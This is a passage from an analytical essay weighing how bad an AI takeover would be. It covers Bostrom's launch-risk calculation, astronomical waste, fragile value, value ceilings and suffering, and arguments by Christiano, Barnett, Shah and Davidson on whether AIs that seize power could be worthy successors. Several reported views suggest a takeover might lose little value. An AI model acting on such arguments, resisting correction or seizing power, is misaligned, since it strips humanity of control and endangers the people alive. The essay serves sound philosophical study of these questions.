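Under the same way of valuing lives, someone who would accept a large risk from AI in return for a longer life still has reason to spend heavily on reducing that risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of output a year to reduce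 AI risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average can hide large differences in how much risk each person should accept. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, then by Bostrom's rule somebody with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and somebody with eight years left up to 71%. Bostrom agrees that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay.

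On an opposing view, a life of about 70 years is a full one and more adds little, so the young have the most to lose and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom replies that people think this because old age now so often brings illness and loneliness, which the medicine in his scenario would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

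That is a fair reply about the value of extra years, but it doesn't address who would get them. If only a tenth of people received the 1,400-year treatment and everyone else gained nothing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the cut-off would still be 77%. For the other nine-tenths, any risk would be a pure loss. Bostrom discusses differences in age and health at length but leaves out most questions about who would share in the benefits.

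Under the rule, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors live 1,400 years in either case. A commenter on LessWrong objected that hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer that to a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that the model is only about when launching raises life expectancy, and leaves out fairness. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. Jones acknowledges that his own model has the same feature, and notes that many people's instinct to treat the two cases differently could justify more caution.

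### Consent, children and the world going on

In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked the eight billion people whom a launch would put at risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent, which he calls a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before a launch, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

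Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice, whoever ought to make it, just as it can inform a patient's. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so people may want to know which way to nudge them. This explains why the calculation could be useful, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because a patient who accepts a risk accepts it only for themselves. If consent matters, a launch that raised everyone's life expectancy could still wrong those who had refused.

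People also want things that QALYs leave out, such as happiness for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may favour waiting for her grandchildren's sake, while they may favour hurrying for hers. He leaves concern for the world's survival to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

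The reply about relatives works only for relatives who are already alive. The wish for the world to continue is harder to dismiss, because it belongs to people who exist now. A person-affecting view that counts what people want, and not just how well their lives go, has to include it. People disagree about how strong this wish is. In the LessWrong comments on Bostrom's paper, one participant pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that people care much less about distant descendants than about living family. Another thought that concern for humanity's future was very strong, if not very coherent.

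Even a modest concern for the future would change the timing of the launch. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for its sake. In the simplest model, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Häggström doubts that the model captures what people want even for themselves. He guesses that if you offered an average person a 1,000-year life and asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return, they would think you were mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. His guess is easy to believe, though it isn't a survey result. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. Häggström says imposing a 95% risk of death on people for that reason would be a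 kind of paternalism he can't support.

### What the 97% figure does and doesn't imply

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it could be part of a more complicated view. He did the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

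Critics find this too convenient. One LessWrong commenter predicted that people would quote the paper to support rushing ahead and fall back on its disclaimers when challenged. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström makes the same accusation more angrily and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. Häggström worries especially about the paper's influence on the heads of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

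The disclaimer affects what the 97% means. It is the level of risk at which launching and never launching give the same number of expected years of life, assuming those are the only two options and only years of life matter. A surgeon who expected a safer technique within a decade wouldn't operate at 96% risk just because operating was better than never operating. The model also gives a failed launch a value of zero, so it leaves out failures that are worse than death.

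### When survivors might live better than now

Bostrom's 97% limit from the person-affecting calculation applies to the probability of extinction, and a takeover doesn't have to kill everyone. He says the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, plausibly even 100% on his assumptions, because some or all people might survive it.

Suppose a takeover is certain and the survivors' years are as good as years are now. Compared with a world without AI, the average person gains if the share of people who survive, multiplied by the survivors' life expectancy, is more than 40 years. If half of humanity dies, as Greenblatt expects on average, the survivors' life expectancy must be more than 80 years. At Levin's figure of 89% dead, it must be more than about 364. A life expectancy of 1,400 years exceeds both thresholds, so by this measure a takeover that killed seven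 billion people could count as a benefit to people now alive. Many readers will see this as a reason to distrust the averaging, and I think they would be right.

 

In case B, the AIs kill nobody, let everyone live comfortably on Earth and waste everything else. Whether living people lose anything depends on the baseline. If the AIs leave human medicine as it is, people live their 40 years, which is no loss compared with a world without AI but a loss of 1,360 years each compared with a world of well-behaved AI. If the AIs also cure ageing, people are far better off than they are today, and about as well off as they would have been with well-behaved AI.

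The main thing missing from this sum is people's freedom. Lowering the quality weight could account for it. If being permanently powerless made life half as good, survivors would each need 80 years, instead of 40, to do as well as they would in a world without AI. But nobody has a reliable way to set that weight. It might be close to 1 for someone who has never had much say over how the world goes, and much lower for someone who values self-government above comfort.

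By contrast, living people would give up very little comfort if they lost the stars. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an average American today has six-sevenths of the highest welfare that any amount of consumption could bring. Owning a galaxy would make each year of that person's life at most a sixth better. People who care what becomes of the galaxies for other reasons would lose more, but if only consumption counts, wasting nearly the whole cosmic endowment does very little harm by the harm criterion.

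## What it means to allocate resources badly

By the allocation criterion, the same waste could be almost everything that is wrong with a takeover. This kind of waste can occur even in an economy that economists would call efficient. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Suppose two AIs hold all the power, and one wants as many paperclips as possible while the other wants staples. They trade metals and territory until neither can get more of what it wants without leaving the other with less. Their economy is now efficient, and it may also have rapid growth, no fraud and no idle factories. But if paperclips and staples are worth nothing, and nobody is conscious to enjoy them, it produces no moral value.

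The allocation criterion measures value per unit of resource. A quarrelsome civilisation that wasted half its energy could do far better by this measure than the two AIs, if the other half supported good lives. Pareto efficiency also doesn't depend on who owns what. If a single AI owns every star, the allocation is Pareto efficient, because nobody else can gain unless that AI loses.

### Astronomical waste

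*Astronomical Waste* makes the best-known argument for caring so much about distant stars. Stars are already burning with nobody using the light. If a civilisation could use that energy to support good lives, each year of delay loses the lives that year's energy would have supported. Bostrom treats his population estimates for the Virgo Supercluster, 10²³ biological humans or 10³⁸ digital minds, as the number of lives lost per century of delay. That is more than 10¹³ biological lives per second, or about 10²⁹ digital ones. (A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the digital figure is nearer 3 × 10²⁸.) He mentions a much larger estimate, 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but doesn't rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could use everything the universe is now losing, which no known technology comes close to doing.

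Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the timing of expansion by only years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point chance of losing everything. So he thinks cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On the same assumption, AIs that left the stars alone for a thousand years and then used them well would waste about a millionth of the total, while AIs that permanently turned the stars into something worthless would waste all of it.

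Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the value lost by expanding late, but writers now often use it for the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly. Carl Shulman, for instance, has used it for what would be lost if an asteroid wiped out humanity.

The argument applies whether a reader values pleasure or other goods, such as friendship, achievement or beauty, provided that a good life doesn't count for less because many others exist or because it comes later. Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds even if only one significant part of what matters adds up in this way.

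It also explains how an existential catastrophe can leave everyone alive, as in case B. Even on Bostrom's cautious estimate, the eight billion people on Earth are less than one ten-trillionth of the number who could have been alive at once in the supercluster. More generous AIs would barely help. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (2025), estimates that if value simply adds up, an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value possible.

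### Fragile value

Bostrom compares a full universe with an empty one. After an AI takeover, the universe would probably be full of something, and that something might be worth a good deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this hope in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He would consider a future of strange beings with pleasures humans couldn't imagine a success. But he thinks such a future would only come about if something in charge wanted it, and that an AI could share nearly all human values and still ruin the future because it lacked one.

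Yudkowsky imagines three such minds. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them (he isn't sure this one is possible). He considers case B close to a total loss, and thinks we should expect AIs to make something worthless by default.

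These examples are persuasive stories, but they don't show how often a small error would be fatal. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model the idea mathematically. In their model, researchers test an AI by checking how often its values match people's across all possible states of the world. If it passes, it optimises the world with ever greater power. In one example, an AI controls two switches where two trains meet. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. The AI gives the first three the same ratings but rates the crash at 1, so it will cause the crash even though it matches people on three-quarters of the settings.

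One mismatch is enough for a catastrophic AI to pass the test if people regard no state of the world as perfect. If they regard some states as perfect, the AI must be wrong about more of them to pass. In a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic set of values always passes, however strict the test is.

An AI can also care about everything people care about but give some of those things the wrong weight. A post on the same work, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, describes an AI that runs a restaurant and values both how many meals it serves and how much customers like them. If it puts too much weight on the number, the plan it rates best may be to serve as many meals as possible, regardless of whether anyone enjoys them.

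These results show which values are possible, not which are likely. The post acknowledges that the catastrophic values in the continuous case are unnatural, since they match people's values nearly everywhere but have a thin spike at the worst possible state. The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation, and Cross and colleagues recommend building AIs that optimise less hard, for example by choosing from a range of fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. So the mathematics supports Yudkowsky's claim that nearly right values can be disastrous, but not his confidence that they would be.

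Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a different reason why value might be fragile. They imagine that the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 has an average score of 0.78 but a value of about 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03.

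They test this against what they call *common-sense utopia*, a society of 100 billion people who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. Even this society could have a ruinous flaw. Its citizens might own conscious digital beings as people now own software, or spend their lives in bliss with no friendship or knowledge. But on some moral views only bliss matters and resources spent on friendship are wasted, so there may be no choice that is safe on every view.

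This result depends mostly on multiplying the factors. If they were added, the future with one terrible score would still be worth 0.78 of the best. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since a life can't be happy unless someone experiences it. It is less obviously right for diversity, because a billion similar happy people still seem worth a lot.

### How much better the best uses might be

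Even a future with no terrible flaw might fall far short of the best one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the name *valorium* for whatever produces the most value per unit of resource, and examines a claim called *extremity of the best*: that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise in three steps:

1. Take all the ways in which future beings might use resources, weighted by how likely each is, assuming that humanity doesn't soon go extinct.
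2. Find the average value per unit of resource among the ordinary good uses. This leaves out anything with zero or negative value, and anything at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile.
3. Find the same average among the very best uses, those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one.

The claim is true if the average for ordinary good uses is less than a thousandth of the average for the very best.

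Nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that nearly everything a future civilisation makes would be worthless. That depends on what somebody is likely to make. General Motors makes cars even though hardly any possible arrangements of metal are cars.

The better evidence comes from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about moments during his epilepsy. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest, but it falls far short of showing that they are a thousand times as intense.

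On the other hand, each doubling of a stimulus tends to add about the same amount of sensation, and some evidence suggests that pleasure follows the same logarithmic rule. That would make extreme pleasures rare. But the rule might hold only within one kind of experience. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is vastly better than eating ice cream.

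MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the full ten years treats the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi expect most people to prefer the ten years or to be unsure. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans also evolved to feel pain more strongly than joy, because a person can die within a few minutes but can't improve their reproductive prospects nearly as much in that time. Minds that evolution didn't shape might be capable of much better experiences.

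All of this assumes that value lies in how experiences feel. If it also lies in things like appreciating beauty, it is hard to compare the deepest possible appreciation with an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset, and MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic.

That is more cautious than *No Easy Eutopia*, which judged it likely that a few uses are far more efficient than the rest. It added that mere uncertainty about this has much the same effect, because the extreme possibilities dominate the average. The 2026 paper points out a problem with this reasoning. If a view on which the best uses are a thousand times better deserves extra weight because so much is at stake, a view on which they are 100,000 times better deserves even more, and so on without end. Still, the 2025 essay's main conclusion, that most futures would achieve less than half of what is possible, only requires the best uses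 to be a bit more than twice as good as typical ones.

Oddly, the extreme claim can make the loss in case B smaller. The best possible future scores 1. If the claim is true and people would have spread everywhere but never found the very best uses, their future would have scored less than about 0.001. The takeover then loses at most about a thousandth of what was possible. If the claim is false and people would have scored 0.3, the loss is 0.3. The more extreme the best uses are, the more the loss depends on whether people would have found them.

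### If value has a ceiling

Case B looks much milder if there is a limit to how good a future can be. On one version of this view, the value of an outcome is

*V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ),

where each *v* is one individual's wellbeing, and *f* rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. This fits a common intuition. Few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, however good the something was.

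Suppose common-sense utopia gets 80% of the way to the ceiling, as in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations. If *f* is the *tanh* function, an example from MacAskill and Assadi, then eight billion people living as well and as long as people in that utopia get only about 9% of the way. Case B would still be a large loss, though the AIs could make up most of it by letting the population grow to 100 billion. If the ceiling were low enough for eight billion happy people to get 80% of the way there, case B would be nearly as good as anything could be. But then the world might already be close to the ceiling, in which case the long-run future would matter much less than Bostrom thought.

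The scope of the ceiling also matters. If it applies to the universe as a whole, alien civilisations count too, and there may be a vast number of them. If so, anything humanity did would move the total only a tiny way along the curve. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost straight, so losing the stars would again mean losing nearly all the value humanity could have added.

So case B is mild only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes. Views of this kind have a serious flaw, because they can favour one option even when another is more likely to leave the universe above any level of value you choose.

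A newer theory sets an upper limit on total value but still implies that case B is a disaster. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, MacAskill proposes that a good experience adds less value the more similar experiences already exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel in the dark, where each good experience lights up a small patch and more light on an already bright patch makes little difference. A comfortable Earth would light up only the part of the wheel that represents human experiences.

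MacAskill argues against the conclusion, hard to avoid on standard theories, that a world of copies of one person can be better than a world of many different people living very good lives. If everyone in the varied world were raised to the level of the best-off person, that would be an improvement, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. Replacing them all with copies of the best-off person would then leave the level of wellbeing unchanged, so standard theories rate the world of copies as equally good, and therefore better than the original. An AI that filled the galaxies with copies of one blissful mind might therefore have made the best use of them on the standard view, but a poor one on the saturation view.

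Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepts this and compares it to choosing a varied life over endless repeats of its best moment. He also mentions Katja Grace's response to Yudkowsky, roughly that it shouldn't be hard to specify something better than one experience on repeat. MacAskill answers that even a joyful and diverse future would miss most of what is possible if all its diversity were of a human kind.

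Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of the map, because people discover what is worth caring about by living, and a planner can't write that down in advance. If so, people on Earth in case B could keep making these discoveries, but the AIs' plans for everywhere else would be worthless, partly because nobody would be living there to find out what matters.

### When several groups divide the resources

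Case B is extreme because the AIs waste everything except Earth. They could instead leave people more than Earth, or some of the AIs could have better values than others. As MacAskill and Assadi note, different groups might control different regions of space. If groups that pursue the best uses hold 30% of the resources, the future is worth at least 30% of the best possible one, even if the rest is worth almost nothing.

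The first division of resources in space could be permanent. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit small targets, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attackers wanted. A small difference in bargaining power at the start might therefore affect who controls those resources for as long as the stars last.

The table shows how much the share matters on two views. It assumes that people use their share as well as possible, that everything else is worthless, and that each of 10²² reachable stars could support ten billion people. The right-hand column also assumes, as before, that 100 billion happy people would be 80% of the way to the ceiling.

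| What people keep | Value with no ceiling (best future = 1) | Value with a low ceiling (ceiling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with 8 billion people | About 10⁻²² | 0.09 |
| The solar system, with 100 billion people | About 10⁻²¹ | 0.8 |
| The Milky Way | About 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 1 |
| A tenth of everything reachable | 0.1 | Almost 1 |

Only the top row is an existential catastrophe if the ceiling is low, but without a ceiling the top three rows all are, and the bottom one might be too. This dependence on the ceiling makes it harder to say where an existential catastrophe begins. Bostrom himself has written that the concept is most useful when futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between.

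Someone who can't choose between the columns might average them, which gives case B about 0.045 but assumes that equally much is at stake in both columns. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing the scale like this. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, when comparing outcomes of a fixed size, people should then have cut the weight they gave the view without a ceiling to less than a billionth of what it had been. It is hard to see why a bigger universe should make that view matter less.

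### When resources go to suffering

A universe of paperclips is worth about zero, but other outcomes can be much worse. MacAskill and Assadi describe an "infernotopia" in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making an infernotopia ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, whereas the value of a wonderful society may grow more slowly than its size. If so, there may be a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad it can be.

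AIs could bring this about without being cruel. For example, they might run conscious programs as tools, with no interest in how the programs felt. In case B with no ceiling on value, one star system full of misery could cancel out all the good on Earth, though both would be trivial next to the loss of the stars' resources. If the AIs used even 1% of their resources in ways that caused misery, that misery would outweigh the good on Earth by a factor of about 10²⁰.

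If the value of an outcome has a low upper limit, a little suffering can matter much more. Suppose we count good and bad things separately, each with its own limit, and one happy star system provides at least half of the maximum good. By symmetry, one miserable star system provides at least half of the maximum bad. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems with joy, except for one full of misery, would then lose at least half of the best possible value.

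We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, but then a tiny change in what a future contains can make an enormous difference to its value. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced many more galaxies of joy, that future would be worth no more than extinction, but adding one happy solar system would make it a mostly great future.

A view may limit how good a future can be without limiting how bad it can be. If common-sense utopia is already near that limit, a universe devoted entirely to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of such a universe would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. So a view on which case B seems mild, because a happy Earth is nearly as good as any future can be, might also favour extinction over taking that risk.

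MacAskill's own, less extreme estimate is that suffering should get perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He also expects future civilisations to miss chances to do good more often than they create suffering. But for people who hold that only suffering matters, the AIs' waste in case B is no loss. It may even be one of the better outcomes, because nothing outside Earth can be hurt.

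## Whether AIs would use resources worse than people would

Case B is a hypothetical in which the AIs waste everything beyond Earth. Real AIs might do better, and people might not do very well either. Judging a takeover by the allocation criterion therefore requires forecasting what both AIs and people would do with the galaxies.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked which AIs people should be happy to see flourish, even if those AIs weren't trying to do what people want. Many people feel that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, which he considers as inaccurate as comparing them to corporations. Automated children might spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art, but an automated PepsiCo might spread just as far while pursuing its own strange version of profit. Christiano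 doesn't claim that a PepsiCo universe would be worthless, but he thinks its value is far from obvious.

He also warns against judging AIs by the sympathy people feel for them. An AI might be able to suffer, so that mistreating it would be wrong, and still want nothing worth having. For the long-run future, what it wants matters much more than whether it can suffer. Companies may also learn to build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy. An automated PepsiCo could then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to giving it the universe would look like a moral monster.

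### Good successors

Christiano calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must produce a future worth at least 0.9.

Christiano's main example is deliberately far-fetched. People simulate an Earth-like planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, and then give that civilisation control of the real world. He thinks it would be particularly likely to be a good successor, because much the same process would have produced it and us. He would first test whether the civilisation would hand its own world to another simulated civilisation rather than run a 10% risk of extinction, and would give it control only if it would. If every kind civilisation followed this rule, they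 would in effect swap universes with one another, and unkind ones would gain nothing from them. If only one civilisation in ten passed the test, people would have to simulate about ten times as many to find one.

A commenter objected that such a civilisation would be a good successor only because it roughly shared our values, in which case it was aligned all along. This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano uses the word for an AI that is trying to do what people want, whereas the simulated civilisation would be pursuing its own aims, which happened to be good.

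Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs in general would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build aligned ones, but said that more thought could move this estimate to zero or to above 90%. He would prefer to build an aligned AI even over an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because people who kept control could hand it over later, after thinking for longer.

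### Conscious AIs and selfish people

The gap between the two futures might be much smaller than Christiano guessed. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that it is plausibly about zero for a total utilitarian, someone who thinks the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing. A total utilitarian has no special reason to prefer human wellbeing, so they would favor human control only if it would lead to more conscious beings, or happier ones.

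Barnett sees no more moral worth in a person's wish for a luxury watch than in an AI's wish for a paperclip. Either wish could belong to a conscious being who would enjoy having it fulfilled. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. The main scientific theories of consciousness don't seem to require biology. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mind is conscious of whatever information it broadcasts to many of its specialised parts, and a computer could do that.

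Bostrom has called a rich civilisation in which nobody is conscious "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks the fear of such a future rests on an unjustified belief that living tissue has some special quality. In the comments on Barnett's post, Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, suggested that even if computers can be conscious, AIs might have no use for pleasure or pain. Animals have to learn and think with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to manage that. When developers train an AI, a separate procedure adjusts the network, and the network never receives its score as an input. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at around 20%, and called the number "very made-up".

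If AIs are conscious, a future run by humans may also be worse than it looks. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that people who create AIs that merit moral consideration will find it extremely hard to avoid both making dangerous AIs and mistreating the AIs they make. A civilisation that kept control of trillions of conscious AIs by mistreating them would be bad on any view that counts their welfare. But AIs in charge might be no kinder to the conscious programs they used as tools.

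Barnett's other argument is that few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, which is becoming less common, people rarely try to add conscious beings to the world, and when they do, it is mostly to raise animals for food. Most people would rather keep land wild than cover it with data centres, even if the data centres could run vast numbers of happy minds.

Barnett expects that with aligned AI, people would spend mostly on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs producing what they buy were conscious would depend on whether conscious AIs were cheaper to run, which would be much the same whether the customers were humans or other AIs. Because developers will train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same human writing, both should pick up human ideas about what is valuable. Barnett concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian,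 and he later put the chance that it does harm by that standard above 30%, perhaps above 40%.

### Deliberate value and by-products

Greenblatt replies that nearly all the value would come from people or AIs who were trying to create it. Computers designed to run the best possible lives would produce far more value than computers that made consumer goods and happened to be conscious. The selfish majority's choices would then hardly matter, and the comparison would be between the altruistic minority of humans and any altruists among the AIs.

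Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10²⁵ digital minds. If ten billion selfish people each had a life a billion times as good as the life of one such mind, together they would produce a millionth as much value as the minds powered by that star.

The altruists might also get most of the resources through trade. In Greenblatt's example, people who want to do as much good as possible hold 10% of the wealth, and people who compete for status hold the other 90%. The status-seekers bid up the price of land on Earth and the prettiest stars but care little about plain computing power, so the altruists can buy nearly all of it cheaply.

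Barnett answers that a utilitarian shouldn't care why a happy experience exists. If an AI used its resources to give itself an extremely good life, that life would count as much as if another AI had provided it out of kindness. Greenblatt replies that current training is more likely to give AIs goals about the outside world than a wish for pleasant experiences of their own.

Barnett is right that a selfish pleasure is worth as much as any other, but selfish beings produce little value unless there are a great many of them. Barnett thinks there might be, because AIs could care more about reproducing than humans do, and humans seem to prefer small, rich populations to large, poor ones. Shah finds it more plausible that humans would care more about reproducing, since most people have at least one child and nothing guarantees that AIs would want any.

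Shah also has a simple model of why somebody should expect to prefer human control. Imagine that there are a million sets of values built from human moral concepts, and that people hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. If aligned AIs give each of the thousand equal weight, Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI instead draws *S* sets at random from the million. Shah's values are among them with probability *S*/1,000,000, and would then have a weight of 1/*S*, so on average they get

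(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000.

By Shah's values, human control is a thousand times better than AI control. The same calculation applies to utilitarianism and to any other view that some people already hold.

Barnett objected that the argument would also count against the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows yet. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it may not last another 500. Shah agreed that this was somewhat worrying, but he expects to have more in common with future people than with AIs because future people share much more of his background.

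The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption that AIs get their values at random. Training doesn't select values at random, so the true difference is probably much smaller. One participant in a LessWrong discussion guessed, with very little confidence in the numbers, that human control would achieve about two thirds of the value that the participant's own considered values could achieve, and AI control about a ninth, which would make human control about six times as good.

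All these estimates assume that people would seriously try to use the galaxies well. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He points out that people seldom ask what would do the most good and often keep doing things they believe are wrong. He guesses that if people kept acting this way, the future would be worth less than 10% of one that followed a compromise between reasonable moral theories, which would itself be worth less than 10% of the best possible future. If so, a takeover that wasted all the resources would lose less than 1% of the value of the best possible future.

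But Bentham's Bulldog wants people to give power to AIs only after strong evidence that they are not scheming, have stable aims and will revise their values for good reasons. They should also have a record of good decisions in less important jobs, such as running a company. An AI that took power by force or fraud would have failed the first of these tests. And if he is right that the right kind of AI would do far better than people, a takeover would also destroy the chance to choose such AIs later.

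### The kind of AI that seizes power

Much of the disagreement between Barnett and Shah was about which AIs they had in mind. Barnett meant AIs that companies had trained to be helpful and agreeable, and that merely didn't share their users' exact preferences, much as employees don't share their employer's. Shah replied that this sounded like fairly successful alignment. Barnett's description may well fit the average AI, but an AI that seizes the world is unlikely to be average.

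Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares a takeover by AIs with one by a person or small group who use AI to seize power. Davidson first argues that the average AI will probably live up to human moral standards better than the average human. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour. Developers can also watch what an AI does, and to some extent what it thinks, much more closely than a society can watch its members.

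The relevant comparison, though, is between the humans who would seize power and the AIs that would. We know roughly how much human values vary, and much less about what future AIs will value. That wider uncertainty can reverse the ranking. Suppose we score values on a scale where the average human gets 0, and anyone below −2 would seize power given the chance. With some invented numbers and bell-shaped distributions, the result is:

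| | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of a score below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The AIs are better on average, but those that would seize power are worse than the humans who would.

Davidson thinks this view is too pessimistic about AIs, because bad values are not the main reason an agent seizes power. An agent with excellent goals might also seize power if it thought it could achieve more that way and had no strong objection to breaking rules. Developers try to give AIs good goals, and separately try to make them *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. A takeover would show that the second effort had failed, but it would be weaker evidence that the first had. Davidson also expects AIs to care about things people can recognise, because he thinks the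 world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn.

The humans who would seize power are also more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. But a dictator who already had everything would have less reason to hurt people. Davidson also gives a lot of weight to competence. Whoever rules will have to handle threats and other problems where a single mistake could do enormous harm, and AIs clever enough to seize the world should make fewer such mistakes. This advantage disappears if the dictator takes advice from equally clever AIs.

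Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AIs would be less bad, but he lists several reasons for doubt. The most serious is that future AIs may learn mainly from automated tasks such as programming, with a computer scoring the results. That could teach them to value making steady progress, writing tidy code and doing only what the task requires. An AI that expanded into space with those values might keep busy with something almost worthless. Davidson thinks that even such AIs would have had some training in kindness, and would create a lot of value while wasting large parts of the future.

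Even if Davidson is right, it doesn't follow that an AI takeover would cost little, because in most cases the alternative is not a human dictator. Suppose a future under broad human control is worth 0.5, a human dictatorship 0.1 and an AI takeover 0.15. If avoiding the AI takeover leaves a one-in-five chance of a human dictatorship, the alternative is worth

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The AIs would then do better than the dictator but still lose nearly two-thirds of the value. Davidson's comparison matters most to someone who has to choose which of the two risks to reduce, for example by making AIs obey their owners more reliably.

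### Replacement catastrophe

In January 2026, Barnett used the idea that AIs could be worthy heirs to argue that AI doesn't pose the kind of risk Bostrom described in *Astronomical Waste*. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, which might leave the stars unused forever, AIs that did so would presumably build their own civilisation and spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but a local and short-term one, because intelligent life from Earth would still have a future.

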